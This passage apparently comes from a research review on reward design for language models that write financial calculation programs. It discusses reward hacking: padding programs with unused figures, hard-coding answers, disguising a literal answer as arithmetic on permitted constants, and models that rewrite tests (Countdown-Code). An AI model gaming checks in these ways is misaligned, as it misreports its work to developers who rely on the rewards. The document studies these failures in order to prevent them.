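Padding did less damage in ten further runs with different models and settings. The model trained on the check for enough features always did worse than one trained on the true score, but the gap was between 0.02 and 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the original runs. In three of the ten runs, the gap was small enough to be due to chance. All the models were small, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

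### Rewarding traced numbers without inviting padding

The same thing could happen in finance if a reward counted the reported figures in a program. A program could read every row of Garmin's table into variables it never uses, return −399.73 as a literal and get full credit for its sources.

Rewarding the share of numbers that have a source would create a different problem. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for the share of sentences in an answer that the source passages supported. One model's reward rose from 87.1 to 98.9, but the proportion of text it copied from the passages rose from 38.8% to 72.8%, and its average answer shrank from 74 words to 14, because short copied answers were the safest way to earn the reward. When they penalized copying, the model declined to answer 64.5% of the questions. A financial program could raise its share of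 sourced numbers by returning a single figure copied from the report, though it would still fail the answer check unless that figure happened to match the expected answer.

A tracing check that starts from the output and requires a source for every number behind it doesn't reward padding in this way. Unused figures don't count, and a figure that does affect the output changes the answer, so adding it has a cost. The check still leaves some tricks open. If it permits the whole numbers from 1 to 10 and powers of ten, this program passes:

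```
(9413 − 9413) − (4 × 100 − 3 × 9 / 100)  =  −399.73
```

Unlike the earlier version that gave −400, this program matches the expected answer to the cent, so a tighter tolerance wouldn't catch it. But it takes more effort to write than the two divisions and the subtraction that answer the question properly. With the tracing check in place, the proper calculation is the easiest program that passes, so a model that can work out −399.73 has little reason to disguise it. This is probably the best argument for putting a tracing check in the reward. The argument is weaker for a model that has the answer but can't do the calculation, such as a teacher that sees the expected answer without a derivation. The developer would then also need an altered-report test or a rule that requires a justification for each constant.

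### Evidence that the answer does not use

Models that work with images can often answer correctly even when the evidence they gather is irrelevant. *CodeV* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied models that crop a photograph to look more closely at part of it. For correct answers to questions about small objects, GPT-4o judged whether any of the crops contained the object. At least one crop did for only 57% of the correct answers from one model, DeepEyes, and 43% from another, Pixel-Reasoner. When none did, the crops weren't the reason the answer was right, though some of these answers may not have been guesses, because the models also saw the whole photograph.

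Hou and colleagues trained their own model with a reward that adds a score for the answer and a smaller score for the crops. A second model scores each crop by whether it helps with the question. It isn't given the first model's code or reasoning, so persuasive wording can't influence it. The first model could pad here too, by cropping almost the whole photograph, so the second model gives a low score if the object is small or barely visible in the crop.

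The trained model made relevant crops about 1.3 to 2 times as often as the other models that used image tools. It also scored higher than a version rewarded only for answers, by 3.0 points on reasoning tests and 2.2 on perception tests. The answer-only version had gradually stopped using the tools and reasoned in text. These results are encouraging, but the relevance test measures nearly the same thing as the reward. A model can also make a relevant crop and not use it, just as a program can open the right table and then return a typed-in answer.

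*Function-Structured Reinforcement Learning with Executable Verifiers for Mathematical Reasoning* (Liu and Xie, 2026) comes closer to rewarding the use of a value. Its model solves a math problem by writing several small Python functions, and a graph specifies which functions depend on which. Part of the reward is for evidence that the functions actually depend on each other in this way. The software looks for a function's result in the text or output of the function that should use it, so mentioning the value in a comment might be enough.

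The dependency reward is worth at most 0.05 out of a possible 4.30. The model's accuracy rose from 43.25% to 67.50% during reinforcement learning, but Liu and Xie didn't test the dependency reward separately, and it is probably too small to explain much of the gain. For a financial program, a more convincing check would be to change the first function's result and see whether the second function's output changes.

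### Cheating that survives an answer filter

A developer can also use a check before reinforcement learning, to decide which programs a model should imitate. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows what can go wrong if that check covers only the result. The model must solve a puzzle by combining given numbers to reach a target. It can edit both the file for its solution and the file that tests the solution, so it can cheat by rewriting the test.

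Khalifa and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini produce about 16,000 solutions and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these had passed by cheating, which nobody had asked o4-mini to do. The researchers trained several models to imitate the whole set, then trained them further by reinforcement learning with the test result as the reward.

The models rarely cheated at the start of reinforcement learning, but several learned to cheat within 100 steps. Two of them, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, ended up cheating in more than 96% of their attempts. Without the imitation stage, neither had learned to cheat. Llama 3.1-8B almost never cheated, even after imitating the same examples.

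The habit also spread to ordinary programming problems. Another model checked Qwen2.5-7B's solutions that passed the visible tests for cheating, such as copying values from those tests. It judged 3% of them to be cheating before any of this training and 38% after it.

Filtering financial programs by their answers has the same weakness. Dong and colleagues filtered theirs this way but didn't follow imitation with reinforcement learning, so the comparison is a warning to others who add that step with similar data.

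The risk in finance is probably smaller. The puzzle-solving model could always edit the test, but a model that sees only a report and a question must work out or remember the answer before it can hard-code it. It is more likely to learn to paste results into its programs than to stop solving problems. Those programs would still earn full reward from an answer check, so reinforcement learning would not correct the habit.

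Removing the cheating examples before imitation training worked best. Cheating stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles properly, more than with any other remedy. Penalizing cheating during reinforcement learning also worked fairly well. Instructions not to cheat reduced cheating but made the model much worse at the puzzles. For financial programs, a tracing check could remove most of the cheating examples in one pass, before any training.

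### Adding, multiplying or discarding

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a question. One is a correct program that passes the tracing check. Three return the right answer as a literal, so they fail the check. The other four use only reported numbers but get the wrong answer. The table shows each attempt's score under GRPO, where a positive score makes an attempt more likely and a negative score makes it less likely.

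| Attempt | Answer only | Answer + 0.5 for tracing | Answer × (1 + 0.2 for tracing) | Answer × tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right and traced (1) | 1.00 | 1.98 | 1.28 | 2.65 |
| Right but hard-coded (3) | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.90 | −0.38 |
| Wrong but traced (4) | −1.00 | −0.90 | −0.99 | −0.38 |

With a bonus of 0.2, the size that Lei and colleagues used, training would still reinforce the hard-coded answers almost as much as with no tracing check. A bonus of 0.5 would reinforce them less, but still reinforce them. Only the last version, where a program must pass both checks to get any reward, would discourage them.

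Mistakes in the tracing check also do more harm in that version. If the check can't match 1.4 billion to 1,400 and rejects a correct program, the program gets the same score as one with a wrong answer. A model trained on a matching rule as strict as the first one Xu and colleagues tried would learn to avoid the kinds of sound calculation the rule rejected. If every correct attempt failed the check, all eight attempts would score zero and the model would learn nothing from the question. *FormaFin* could use a strict condition because each loan formula had a fixed list of parameters, so there was little doubt about whether a formula used them.

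Adding the check's score to the reward also causes a problem on hard questions. If all eight attempts are wrong, those with numbers traced to the report still score best, so the model could learn to return any number on the page. Liu and Xie reduce this risk by giving a wrong answer only a quarter of the credit for good intermediate steps. With their weights, a wrong answer can score at most 1.45, while a correct answer in the right format scores at least 1.60. Penalties are also a form of adding, and the ones Jin and colleagues use leave a correct hard-coded answer with most of its reward.

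Some rewards combine these methods. In *EviDARL* (2026), one model selects evidence from several tables and a second model answers from it. The first model receives no reward if its output fails to execute. Otherwise it receives 0.70 if the second model gets the right answer, 0.20 if the evidence includes every necessary column and 0.10 for format, minus penalties. The first model could always include the necessary columns by keeping every column, so the reward needs a penalty to discourage this. The largest penalty, 0.25, appears to be for returning whole tables.

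If the developer uses the tracing check only to discard examples, the check's mistakes matter less. A wrongly rejected program is one fewer example, and nothing teaches the model to avoid programs like it. The model also can't try thousands of variations against the check. But it can still learn bad habits later. In *DataTrace* (2026), AI agents had to find the cause of a problem in data. Training them on reference solutions increased the share of correct answers that lacked supporting evidence. Two rounds of reinforcement learning that rewarded evidence on correct answers brought that share below its starting level, and accuracy rose as well.

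*DataTrace* and *Countdown-Code* deal with different problems, which is why they seem to disagree about whether cleaning the data is enough. In *Countdown-Code*, the cheating came from the examples, so removing those examples eliminated most of it. In *DataTrace*, the reference solutions were sound, but the agents still learned to reach answers without the evidence. It therefore seems sensible to discard untraced programs first, because this takes little effort, and to add the check to the reward only if hard-coded answers appear during reinforcement learning.

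Ordinary software, rather than a language model, should trace the numbers back to the report. In *TATTOO*, Zou, Roy and colleagues (2025) tested a 72-billion-parameter model built to score individual reasoning steps. They took 500 responses and replaced the part of the table each had retrieved with a random part of the same table. The model's scores hardly changed, so using them as a reward would have taught almost nothing about using the right figures. Some language-model judges do better. One that Arunkumar and colleagues used as a reward did no measurable harm, and in a separate test it had ranked good and bad explanations correctly about 91% of the time. A developer could test a judge for finance by swapping operands in correct programs and checking whether its scores drop.

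### The closest run on TAT-QA

No published work seems to have used reinforcement learning with a tracing check in the reward to train models to write programs for FinQA or TAT-QA. FinQANet could write only certain numbers, but this limit was not part of a reward.

The closest example is a training run on TAT-QA in *MERIT* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2026). The eight-billion-parameter model reads an image of a table and writes out its reasoning, citing each cell by row, column and value. Before reinforcement learning, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote example solutions after being given the expected answers. GPT-5.5 then checked the cited cells, the answer, and whether every operand came from a cited cell or an earlier result. Of 2,000 solutions for TAT-QA, 1,660 passed.

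The reward in the next stage gives 1 point for the answer and up to 0.5 each for the cited cells, the calculation and the format. The calculation gets 0.5 if it produces the reference result and uses only numbers from cited cells or earlier steps. This is close to a tracing check, but taken literally, it would reject an average of two years because the divisor 2 doesn't come from a cell or an earlier step. The score for cited cells is closer to a role check because it compares them with the cells in a verified solution.

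On the TAT-QA question about basic earnings per share, a model that subtracts the right figures, 0.53 − 0.47, can earn the full 2.5 points. One that subtracts the diluted figures, 0.52 − 0.46, loses only the half point for cited cells and earns 2.0. A model that cites the right cells but types in 0.06 without calculating it loses the half points for calculation and format, because the format requires a calculation. It earns 1.5, compared with 1.0 for a wrong calculation from the right cells.

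Jiang and colleagues trained versions with different parts of the reward:

| Reward, in addition to format | TAT-QA accuracy | Average over five datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 87.18% | 85.01% |
| Answer and cited cells | 87.05% | 85.11% |
| Answer and calculation | 88.08% | 85.39% |
| All three | 87.56% | 85.45% |

The percentages fit a test set of 772 questions, so the calculation reward added about seven correct answers on TAT-QA and the reward for cited cells removed one. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, but they suggest that checking sources during training needn't make answers less accurate. The comparison measures only final answers, so it doesn't show whether the extra rewards made the model's numbers easier to trace. All four versions had also been trained to imitate examples with verified sources, so even the version rewarded only for its answers may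 have had few hard-coded answers to correct.

Jiang and colleagues used FinQA only for testing. The trained model scored 47.60% on it, slightly below the original model's 48.55%, so whatever it gained on TAT-QA didn't carry over.

### An experiment on FinQA programs

A direct test would train copies of one model to write Python for FinQA's training questions. Each copy would first imitate programs that passed the answer check and then go through the same amount of reinforcement learning:

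| Copy | Filter for imitation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | Answer | Answer |
| B | Answer and tracing | Answer |
| C | Answer | Answer × (1 + 0.2 for tracing) |
| D | Answer | Answer × tracing |

Comparing A with B would show whether cleaning the examples is enough, and comparing A with C and D would show what the tracing check adds as a reward. The researchers could repeat the experiment with 1% of the imitation programs made hard-coded, to see whether hard-coding becomes more common, as it did in *Countdown-Code*. They would still filter copy B's examples after making this change.

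Accuracy on the original questions would be a poor measure of the result. For a model that gets 75% of FinQA's 1,147 test questions right, the margin of error is about 2.5 points either way, larger than any of the differences on TAT-QA in the studies by Lei and Jiang. The pass rate on the tracing check would also be a poor measure, because C and D would have been trained to pass it.

An altered-report test would be fairer, since none of the copies would have trained on it. The researchers would compare each program with a reference program checked by a person, and also have each copy write a new program for the altered report. If D did better than A only when the researchers reran the old programs, the model would have learned from the reward to leave its calculation in the code. If D also wrote better new programs, it would have become better at answering the questions.

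The researchers should also read a sample of D's programs from late in training. Those programs are the most likely to show whether the model learned to build answers out of permitted constants or to exploit an unforeseen gap in the matching rule.
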